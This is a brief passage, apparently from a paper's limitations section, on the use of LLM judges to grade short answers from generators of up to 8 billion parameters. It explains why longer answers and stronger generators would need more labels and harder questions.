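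All the answers in the experiment were short, and the largest generator had 8 billion parameters. Longer answers are at least as hard to judge, and they vary more in length, so a shared length bias could distort the results more. Stronger generators make fewer mistakes, which lowers the NPV of any given judge on ordinary questions. An evaluator working with either will probably need more labels than the study used, and questions hard enough to produce a reasonable number of wrong answers.
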